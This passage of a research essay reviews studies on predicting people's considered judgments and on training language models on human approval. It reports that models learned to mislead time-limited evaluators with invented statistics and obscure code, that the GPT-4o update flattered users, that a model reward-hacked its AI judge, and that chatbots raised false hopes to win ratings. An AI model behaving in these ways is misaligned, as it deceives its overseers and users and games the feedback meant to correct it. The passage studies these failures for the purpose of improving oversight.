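The other clairvoyant model allowed for this by predicting one figure for every true statement and another for every false one, each the average of people's answers in such cases. On political statements it beat every algorithm in the study. On estimation questions the best algorithm beat it, probably because other people's answers, unlike the truth alone, show which questions are hard. Evans and colleagues inferred that a language model able to work out the correct answers would improve the predictions. Such a model would also have to learn how far people fall short of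 those answers.

The tenant needs the deposit deadline given in the statute, not a prediction of the rater's answer, which may be mistaken. But Evans studied slow judgments because the important ones depend on preferences, which are not true or false. The theme-park visitor's verdict on his day can't be checked against a correct answer, so an AI planning his next day out has to predict it. The researchers started a third task of this kind, asking scientists how useful a machine-learning paper was for their own research, but too few volunteers took part.

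The size of the gap also depends on how long people think. With five days and a library, nearly everyone would find out what a blue whale weighs, so the true weight would be an excellent prediction of their answers. The clairvoyant result therefore partly reflects how little people can work out in a few minutes.

### What a few minutes of thought changed

Evans and colleagues listed three main faults in their data. First, the fast and slow answers were too similar. Second, differences between people were hard to tell from noise, partly because half the participants answered five questions or fewer. The researchers couldn't rule out that the best two thirds were all equally skilled. Third, the algorithms could make little use of the questions' wording. With fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, the language models they tried tended to memorize the training examples instead of learning what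 made a question difficult.

Some of the questions needed little thought. One asked whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, was less than 15 million. Moscow has more than 12 million people, so anyone who knows roughly how big it is can answer once they see that the angle is more than a degree or two, and four more minutes would not help them.

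In the pilot, the average of people's quickest answers to each estimation question was on the correct side 59% of the time, compared with 79% for their slowest answers. For political statements the rise was smaller, from 56% to 65%. People mostly used much less time than they were allowed. With more time they became a little more accurate and much more confident, and their squared error on political statements tended to rise. An algorithm that predicted these slow answers perfectly would reproduce people's overconfidence as well as what they learned from their research.

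How long people take is a weak measure of how much they reflect. What they have to do with the time seems to matter at least as much. *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?* compares ways of getting people to reconsider a first answer. People required to take at least ten seconds spent a median of 14 seconds, while those who also had to explain their reasoning spent a median of 41.

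More time can also change what people base a judgment on without clearly improving the judgment. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) cites research in which people who had to wait before deciding whether someone broke a rule paid more attention to the rule's wording. One explanation is that the delay let them suppress an immediate moral reaction. With even more thought, some of them might have preferred that reaction.

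The 2018 volunteers worked alone, so nobody raised objections they had missed, and they could not gather new facts on the estimation questions. Their slow answers were reconsidered answers to factual questions, which are far from reflective judgments. The researchers suggested using tasks that need more research and where each extra bit of work helps, but conceded that progress might be difficult at the time. Ought later discontinued the website that collected the data.

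### Language models on similar tasks

Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025), in *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, nearly repeated the experiment with language models. Sixty people read a short passage, solved a riddle as a distraction and then quickly judged whether a conclusion followed. Later they judged again with the passage and conclusion shown together. This time they had two minutes and wrote down their reasons. When a question described a crime and a suspect who didn't fit it, people often changed their judgment of the suspect from probably guilty to probably innocent.

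The models predicted the most common slow answer about as well as the most common fast one. This is some evidence that considered answers are not much harder to predict, but the study had only 45 questions, and the fast answers depended on memory as well as haste. The models were poor at predicting how much people would disagree. Nighojkar and colleagues left it to future work to predict slow answers from fast ones.

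Newer models can answer far more questions correctly than the algorithms of 2018, but they have the same problem as the first clairvoyant model. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) prompted six models to answer reading questions as a typical Norwegian fifth-grader would, and the prompt said that the pupil might make mistakes. The models got between 96% and 99% right, while real pupils got 69%. Random guessing reproduced the spread of the pupils' scores better than any of the models. The gap between models and pupils narrowed when Balog and Bakken limited how many facts a model could carry over from the text.

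Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave more than twenty models exam questions with the correct answers and asked how difficult students would find them. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation, the models averaged 0.28. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44, so models that were better at answering the questions were not reliably better at predicting their difficulty for students. Averaging GPT-5's estimates across several imagined levels of student raised its score to 0.47.

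These studies mostly relied on instructions in a prompt. A model trained on people's real answers might do better, although *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found a similar excess of knowledge and rationality in models that had extensive data about the people they were imitating. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) had more success by building limits into the simulation. Readers in that study answered 35% of questions correctly, and a model answering directly got 92%. Simulated readers with a restricted memory, the option of saying "I don't know" and some further adjustments got 39%. Predicting one person's judgment, however, requires a model to miss the same questions that people miss, which is harder than matching their overall score.

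Predicting an actual change of mind has proved difficult too. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes it. Eight models, each playing the person who had posted, judged whether a given reply had succeeded. They were wrong between 41% and 46% of the time, on a set where half the replies had worked and a coin would be wrong 50% of the time. Novel arguments persuaded people more, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. (*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) makes a related comparison for political opinions before and after a briefing.)

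Academic peer review provides first and later judgments by the same person. In *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026), reviewers changed the overall score in 29.7% of reviews after the submitting authors replied. Four models predicted scores from the text of the original review, and three predicted the later score more accurately than the first. This doesn't show that the models anticipated how reviewers would change their minds, because reviewers' scores may simply move closer together after the replies. That would make the later scores easier to predict.

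The most encouraging result comes from *GDPval* (2025), in which experts compared documents and other work products from their own occupations, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. A model trained to grade in the same way agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. So a model can predict some slow judgments nearly as well as a second expert would. These figures don't show which experts would have changed their minds after discussing their disagreements.

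## Language models trained on quick approval

The volunteers in the 2018 experiment judged statements that nobody had tailored to please them. Training a language model on ratings, by contrast, can push it towards answers that raters misjudge, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's item 20. Training could therefore widen the gap between quick and considered judgments.

### Approval without correctness

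Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this widening in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They distinguished the reward used in training, the verdict of a person with limited time, and the verdict experts would reach with no time limit. These correspond roughly to the predicted rating, the actual rating and the reflective judgment.

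In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a Python program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own tests. Each problem had an average of 34 official tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

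For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's evaluations of arguments about such passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model for the programming task, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest official tests. They chose this crude rule because evaluators in a pilot usually wrote only two or three simple tests. Passing the two tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators, while actual correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The rule predicted ratings well partly because programs could pass the two tests despite faults that the evaluators also missed.

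In each task, evaluators judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. Training barely changed how often the models were correct. The table shows the evaluators' verdicts before and after training. Its last row covers only questions that both versions got wrong.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
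|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Even before the model was trained, three minutes was too little time for the reading task, and evaluators did only slightly better than chance. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, they did worse than chance. The decline wasn't due to less effort, since evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

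The trained models were better than before at defending wrong answers. They invented statistics that evaluators found convincing, and their arguments contained fewer contradictions. Their programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the programs passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests but all of the evaluator's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

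### A flaw in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, tried to build on this work and found that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the code, which cut each passage off after a few hundred words. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. The model being trained could rarely produce the right answer except by guessing, and the reward model couldn't have identified it, so training could only reward persuasive arguments.

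Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the reading task with a newer model, gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy barely rose above chance. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original pattern depended on more than the missing text.

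According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic, since people who evaluate answers often lack time and information too. That fairly describes many raters, but it is a poor defence of training a model on questions it can't answer. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three training set-ups and none of the human evaluations, which limits their critique. About a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were also cut short, a milder version of the same fault.

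The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people, but it does show that the evaluators approved most of the wrong answers once a model had learned to argue well. Together, the two studies suggest that training on approval can make a model more accurate when the model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognize it. Training is more likely to teach persuasion when either condition fails, as might happen on tasks too hard for the people who supply the ratings.

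### Ratings before and after the consequences

An evaluator with three minutes has to guess how useful an answer will turn out to be, and the answer itself influences the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed collecting the rating after the evaluator has seen the answer's consequences. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, simulates those consequences so that no one is harmed by real ones. In their main example, they train a shop's chatbot.

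1. A simulated customer with one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the chatbot about three products. The chatbot can see all their features, but the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. Another language model, acting as a "world model", works out what happens next, such as whether the new television has 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator, also simulated, learns the outcome and says which of two shops gave the better service.
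5. Training makes the chatbot's answers more like the ones that evaluators preferred.

Ordinary training leaves out the third step. The evaluator's verdict then depends on what the customer expects from the television, so the chatbot can improve the verdict by raising false hopes. Including the third step prevents this, because the world model predicts the outcome without using the chatbot's claims. The world model doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot model itself as the world model, the method still worked, though slightly less well.

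The score for real benefit to a customer was −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest cost $1,438 would score 0.77. In one simulation, training on immediate feedback produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 but an average benefit of −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight instead produced an average satisfaction of 0.41 and an average benefit of 0.18.

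Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, talked to one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. Liang and colleagues counted a return as regret.

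| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

If we use the second rating as a proxy for the reflective judgment, the average target gap was 1.09 points for the first chatbot and almost zero for the second. A developer who saw only the first ratings, or perfect predictions of them, would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

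The second rating is only a partial substitute for reflective judgment, because reflection involves more than learning the outcome. Participants didn't discuss the purchase with anyone or ask themselves whether 8K resolution was worth wanting, and the requirement wasn't their own. Learning the outcome would help the tenant who trusted the sixty-day deadline, since he would find out that he had complained too late, but it wouldn't help the theme-park visitor, who already knows how his day went.

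Hindsight can also miss problems that the customer never discovers. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight left out a $770 model that had them and mentioned only a $950 one. The customer bought it and it met the requirement, so the customer had no reason to complain in the simulated outcome. A fuller version of the method, which shows evaluators more of the hindsight information, should catch some such omissions.

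The length of the simulation also matters. Liang and colleagues assume that each step into the future counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. If the simulation covers N steps after the conversation, the part it leaves out can be at most γᴺ⁺¹ of the largest possible difference between two ways of acting. With N = 50, this limit is about 0.5% for γ = 0.9, but about 60% for someone who cares nearly as much about the distant future as about tomorrow (γ = 0.99). A simulation would have to run for a very long time to reveal a harm like that of leaded petrol, and the world model would have to predict it.

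### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can reward misleading people, and say this has already happened in commercial products through feedback from ordinary users rather than paid raters. OpenAI described one such case in 2025. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

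In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, describes an additional reward signal in the update, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but it also thought that users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

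The thumbs-up data may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up data, so the size of that effect is unknown.

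Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

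The users' approval was a real rating, not a predicted one. Unlike the over-optimized summaries in Davis's example, the answers here seem to have pleased people, so a more accurate predictor of their ratings wouldn't have helped. But the case doesn't cleanly measure the target gap, because OpenAI judged the update to be bad after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, and didn't report whether the users who had liked it changed their minds.

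OpenAI first edited the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version of the model. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even when user tests looked good, and that it would take its testers' impressions more seriously. This last change gives a few people's considered judgment some power to overrule many quick ratings, but it depends on the testers noticing the problem, and in April they had only partly noticed it.

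### Whether people come to regret flattery

Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction will help only if people eventually tire of flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that affirmed their views, and others with a neutral or challenging one. Those with the affirming chatbot consistently rated their conversations as more helpful, and they felt increasingly understood by it as the study went on.

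They did end up slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for those who had the neutral chatbot. A person could easily fail to connect such a change with the chatbot, in which case it would never show up in the chatbot's ratings, even if the developers collected them for years.

Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. So choosing the affirming chatbot isn't clearly a mistake. Someone who wants comfort after a bad day might endorse that choice on reflection, but the tenant who wants to know a deadline would not.

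Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version instructed to put accuracy first was still right at the end 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. They rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the version with no special instructions, and they trusted the accuracy-first version less.

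Making the ordinary version more sycophantic didn't significantly raise its ratings, perhaps because it was already so agreeable. Flattery didn't clearly harm people's work either. In another study, 198 people revised emails with a chatbot's feedback, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. Naveed and Fain caution that the accurate version may also have sounded colder. They measured its accuracy on tasks other than the ones people rated, so the low ratings don't show that anyone knowingly preferred a false answer.

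In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, even though such answers could worsen their judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to showing regret, because it examines real conversations with the chatbot Claude that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Users tended to favour conversations that could disempower them, for example by distorting their value judgments or actions. Ratings were lower where there were signs that such a distortion had happened. But those signs often included expressions of regret, so the lower ratings partly reflect how the researchers identified the cases.

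The evidence that people give flattery higher ratings is much stronger than the evidence that they later take those ratings back. The clearest reversal came in the shopping study, where the chatbot made a false claim about a product and the buyer found out within minutes. People flattered about a quarrel or a career plan seldom learn so quickly whether the chatbot was right.

### More time, training and AI help for raters

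Extra time can close the gap between quick approval and considered judgment when evaluators are able to find the answer. In the reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, so unlimited reading time fixes the hurried evaluators' mistakes almost by definition. Short training and better pay helped less. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators practice examples, checked their skills, and paid them twice as much for a correct verdict on a reading question as for a wrong one, but the evaluators still approved most of the trained models' wrong answers.

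Help from an AI system would take less time than hours of reading. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on tasks such as checking facts, spotting deception and recognizing unsafe plans. Some raters worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers with reasons, in random order. A third group used an AI assistant that split the task into smaller questions, suggested answers where it was confident and left the rest to the rater. Shi and colleagues used the most common answer from three raters on each item.

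Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But raters with help made different mistakes. Claude Sonnet, which supplied the candidate answers, was wrong on about 347 of every 1,000 items when working alone. Raters without help got 127 of those right, while raters who saw the candidate answers got only about 71 right. They made up for most of the loss by agreeing with the model more often when it was correct.

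With either kind of help, raters' errors were closer to the model's own, which is a problem for someone who wants to correct the model. Raters without help recognized 89.7% of the unsafe plans in one set of tasks, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% for the two groups with help. Even when the right answer was among the candidates, raters rarely chose it if the model had ranked another one first, although they couldn't see the ranking. Shi and colleagues note that their comparison doesn't isolate the causal effect of the help. On some tasks, the model could search the web when it worked alone, but the assistants couldn't.

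Another approach keeps people's judgments independent and uses them where the model is weakest. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims more accurately than a model when the model's confidence was low, and less accurately when it was high. Shi and colleagues calculated that always choosing correctly between Sonnet and unassisted raters would give 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. None of their selection methods reliably came close to 78.0%, and on average even the best did slightly worse than using only the more accurate source.

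A rater could also hear objections to an answer before judging it, which is part of what reflection is supposed to provide. In debate, one AI system answers a question, another criticizes the answer, and a judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model this way on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. (In RLAIF, an AI system gives the feedback used for training.) Without a critic, the model soon learned to get the judge to accept wrong solutions, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when there was a critic.

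Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the difference. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with the critic, which is more useful because developers who lack the true answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall, and so don't know when to stop training.

Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited how much the critic could write. In early trials without a limit, its critiques kept getting longer and it won nearly every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they can keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar experiment by other researchers, in which critics learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

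The judge in these experiments was an AI system, and results with human judges are less consistent. In the studies that Kenton and colleagues review, early debates between people did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy. A later study found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Debate is most likely to help when the critic can point to something the judge can check. For example, a critic of the deposit answer could name the section of the statute that sets thirty days, and the rater might confirm it in the minute she has. Debate would probably help less with the theme-park visitor's verdict, because a critic could only remind him of the queues.

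## Simulated citizens compared with real deliberative polls

A deliberative poll gives people much more opportunity to reflect than the 2018 experiment, in which they thought again on their own for a few minutes, or the hindsight study, in which shoppers learned only how one purchase turned out. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading, bring them together for several days of discussion, and then ask the same questions again. Two studies in 2026 tested whether language models playing such citizens would change their answers as the real ones had. The models mostly got the changes wrong, but they also got many of the starting opinions wrong, so the studies are weak evidence that considered judgments are harder to predict than quick ones.

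### What a deliberative poll measures

An ordinary poll shows what the public thinks, even if people have given the issue little thought. *Considered Opinions*, an account of deliberative polling in Britain, says that a deliberative poll should show what people would think if they "thought more earnestly" and knew more. Christiano's agent Arthur has to answer nearly the same question about Hugh, but in a deliberative poll a few hundred people actually do the thinking.

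*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters came to Dallas for a long weekend. They read arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, discussed them in moderated groups of about 13, and put questions to experts who disagreed with one another. Before and after the weekend, they rated each proposal from 0 to 10 in a confidential questionnaire. Nobody had to vote in public or reach an agreement. A control group of 844 people answered nearly the same questions without the reading or the discussions, and their opinions hardly changed.

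Some of the participants' opinions changed substantially. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. Members of each party also grew considerably warmer towards the other. Republicans' mean rating on refugees fell from 7.05 to 4.72, so their average target gap was 2.33 points if we treat the second answers as reflective judgments.

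However, the second answers are only a partial substitute for reflective judgments, which people have to stand by. Fishkin and colleagues found that some effects of the weekend faded, while others, such as effects on voting intentions, were still large more than a year later. In Stanford's *America in One Room Climate and Energy*, the organisers of a later poll said that people return to their old opinions "to some degree" when they go home. A participant who drifts back might have forgotten good arguments or might have been going along with the people around her.

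Other participants clearly do influence people's opinions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three large deliberative polls and finds that the support people voiced in discussion strongly predicted how opinions changed, especially when speakers justified their views well. It is reassuring that good reasons increased the effect, but the reasons a participant hears depend partly on her group. Another group might have led her to another conclusion, just as the theme-park visitor's verdict depended on which friend spoke first. Organisers make another normative assumption when they decide which experts and arguments make a programme balanced.

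Deliberative polls are also more informative about groups than about individuals. In America in One Room, people's answers to five questions about the opposing party changed by an average of 2.09 points up or down, but most of these changes cancelled out, leaving a net change of −0.21. An AI could predict the net change perfectly and still be wrong about how nearly everyone's answers changed.

### Simulated voters in America in One Room

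In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Ahmed Wali and Hassaan Tayyab gave a language model a description of each of the 526 participants, called a persona, and told it to answer as that person would. Each persona listed 13 attributes, including party, age, race, income and state. The model answered each question with a number from 0 to 10. It then answered again in response to a separate prompt that included the briefing material but not its earlier answer.

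GPT-5.1 answered 72 questions for every persona, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 for every persona, and three other models answered 20 for 100 personas. The most striking results came from the five questions about the opposing party, which asked for agreement with statements such as "They are not thinking clearly."

| | Average change after the briefing or the weekend | Wali and Tayyab's description |
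|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | Rigidity |

A negative number here mostly means less hostility. Reversal means a model moved in the opposite direction from people, as GPT-5.1 did whether it was simulating Democrats, Republicans or independents. Overshoot means it moved in the same direction as people but much too far, and rigidity means it barely moved.

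The way Wali and Tayyab averaged the answers inflates the overshoot. Four of the statements are hostile, but the fifth is that the other side has good reasons for its views. People agreed with it 1.01 points more after deliberating, and the average counts this as increased hostility. Reversing the sign for that statement changes the human figure from −0.21 to −0.62, Gemini's to −1.31 and GPT-5.1's to +0.53. Gemini's shift is then about twice the human shift instead of six and a half times, while GPT-5.1's is still in the wrong direction.

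The question wording probably contributed too. The original questions said "those people" and relied on context to show that this meant the opposing party. When Wali and Tayyab named the party and left out independents, Gemini's change shrank from −1.36 to −0.34, close to the human figure. GPT-5.1 still became 0.24 points more hostile.

GPT-5.1 did better on policy proposals than on statements about the other party. It moved in the opposite direction from people on 12 of the 47 proposals, compared with four of the five statements. Five statements are too few for a firm comparison, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after Wali and Tayyab corrected for the number of tests they ran. GPT-5.1's average change across all the proposals was also close to people's, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because increases on some proposals cancel decreases on others. About 48%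 of people's answers on policy moved by at least two points, compared with about 8% of GPT-5.1's, though some of the human movement is presumably noise.

Wali and Tayyab suggest that the models reproduce stereotypes of partisans instead of predicting how someone would respond to the briefing. They call this self-sycophancy because the model's answers conform to its own picture of the persona. To test whether political content was responsible, they replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1's reversal disappeared, and its answers and Gemini's both became 0.75 points less hostile.

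That supports their view that political material triggers the reversal. But an article about pasta gives no reason to think better of the opposing party, so putting almost any long text before the question may change the answer. Compared with the irrelevant articles, the political briefing made GPT-5.1 more hostile by 1.25 points and Gemini less hostile by 0.61 points. Gemini's response to the briefing looks much less extreme on this comparison.

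A bigger difficulty is that the models only read the briefing, while the real participants also spent a weekend talking. Wali and Tayyab acknowledge this, but it may matter more than they suggest. According to Fishkin and colleagues, earlier polls that separated the effects of information and discussion found little or no opinion change among people who only received information. An accurate simulation of someone who only read the briefing might therefore show almost no change, as DeepSeek V3 did.

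DeepSeek probably didn't reach that result by simulating people well. About 97% of its answers about the opposing party moved by less than a point, compared with about a quarter of people's answers. Still, the net change in people's answers after a weekend of discussion is the wrong standard for a model that has only read a briefing.

Letting the personas read one another's comments made the comparison fairer. GPT-5.1's change then fell from +0.50 to +0.17, while Gemini's overshoot grew from 6.5 to 18 times the human figure, on the original scoring.

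### Simulated citizens and two nuclear reactors

The second study used newer models and let them talk to one another. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) recreated a 2017 South Korean poll. President Moon Jae-in had promised to scrap two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but agreed to accept the outcome of a public consultation. According to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, 471 citizens took part to the end. They received a 70-page book with a chapter by each side, and half the copies had the chapters in reverse order.

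In the final survey, 59.5% favoured resuming construction, but the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2017) reported that slightly more than half of the panel still wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. The committee cited stable electricity supply as a main reason for resuming, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*.

Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated citizens from real records of the first survey, selecting records to match the panel's age, sex and starting opinions. Each persona included the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their answer about the reactors. Each simulated citizen chose a side, read short summaries of both cases and chose again. Groups of six then debated for three rounds, and each member chose privately after every round.

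As a control, the researchers ran a "sealed monologue", in which each simulated citizen spoke three times but saw only its own earlier remarks. If the debates worked by exposing participants to one another's arguments, the monologues should have ended differently from the debates.

The table gives the percentage who favoured resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| | Before information | After information | After debate | After monologue |
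|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, whether or not the simulated citizens could see one another's arguments. Each model's debates and monologues ended within nine points of each other. Predicting no change from the first survey's 57.0% would have missed the panel's final figure by 2.2 points, while the simulated debates missed it by 10 to 29 points.

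The panel's percentage stayed steady even though the undecided share fell from 35.8% to 3.3%. As a share of everyone, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. When Jang and colleagues added an undecided option for the models, the undecided share also fell during the exercise in every model, but the starting and final levels were often far from the panel's.

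Jang and colleagues also ran debates on policy questions from two national surveys. When a group started with three members on each side, 35% to 50% of the simulated citizens switched sides. In five of the six models, the average result was almost the same when the citizens couldn't see one another's words, although individual groups sometimes ended differently, mostly on the question that had divided the personas most evenly. A one-line reminder of their own starting position had a much larger effect. With GPT-6-sol playing the citizens, it cut the share who switched from about half to almost none.

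The reactor experiment tested influence more directly. Jang and colleagues had the simulated citizens read an argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. With GPT-6-sol, 93% switched sides when the argument was presented as their own last remark, 75% when no source was named, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. In real deliberative polls, what other participants say strongly predicts opinion change.

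None of this would have been apparent from the transcripts. On the policy questions, debates in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as the others for justification, respect and responsiveness. A developer who read only the transcripts could easily think the simulated citizens were persuading one another.

### Why knowing the result didn't help

When Jang and colleagues asked directly, without a persona, what the panel had recommended in 2017, all six models gave the correct answer, which was to resume construction. The same models recommended the opposite when simulating the panel's members, so their errors were not due to lacking information about the outcome.

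The researchers repeated the simulation with an invented name for the plant to check whether this knowledge was distorting the results. No model came more than two points closer to the real result, and three moved further away. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45.0% to 18.7%. If anything, recognising the real reactors may have helped some models.

The direct answers don't show that the models could have forecast the outcome, because the models may have recalled the published result. They do show that a model can produce a poor simulation even when it can give the right answer directly. The simulation prompt asked which side one particular citizen was closer to, and a citizen could easily disagree with the panel's majority, so the verdict alone would not determine her side.

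A short description of a person also leaves out most of what determines their opinions. In one of the national surveys, respondents chose two options from a long list on each of several questions. Two respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 4% to 8% of the time. When GPT-6-sol played two personas who shared those attributes, they picked the same pair 46% or 47% of the time.

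Part of the reason may be that a model gives its single best guess for each persona. Suppose 60% of people who fit a description favour resuming construction. A model that always gives the more likely answer will say "resume" for all of them, turning 60% into 100%. Letting the model vary its answers at random should reduce this problem, but when Jang and colleagues tried it on the national surveys, the average gap between personas and people stayed at 31 percentage points.

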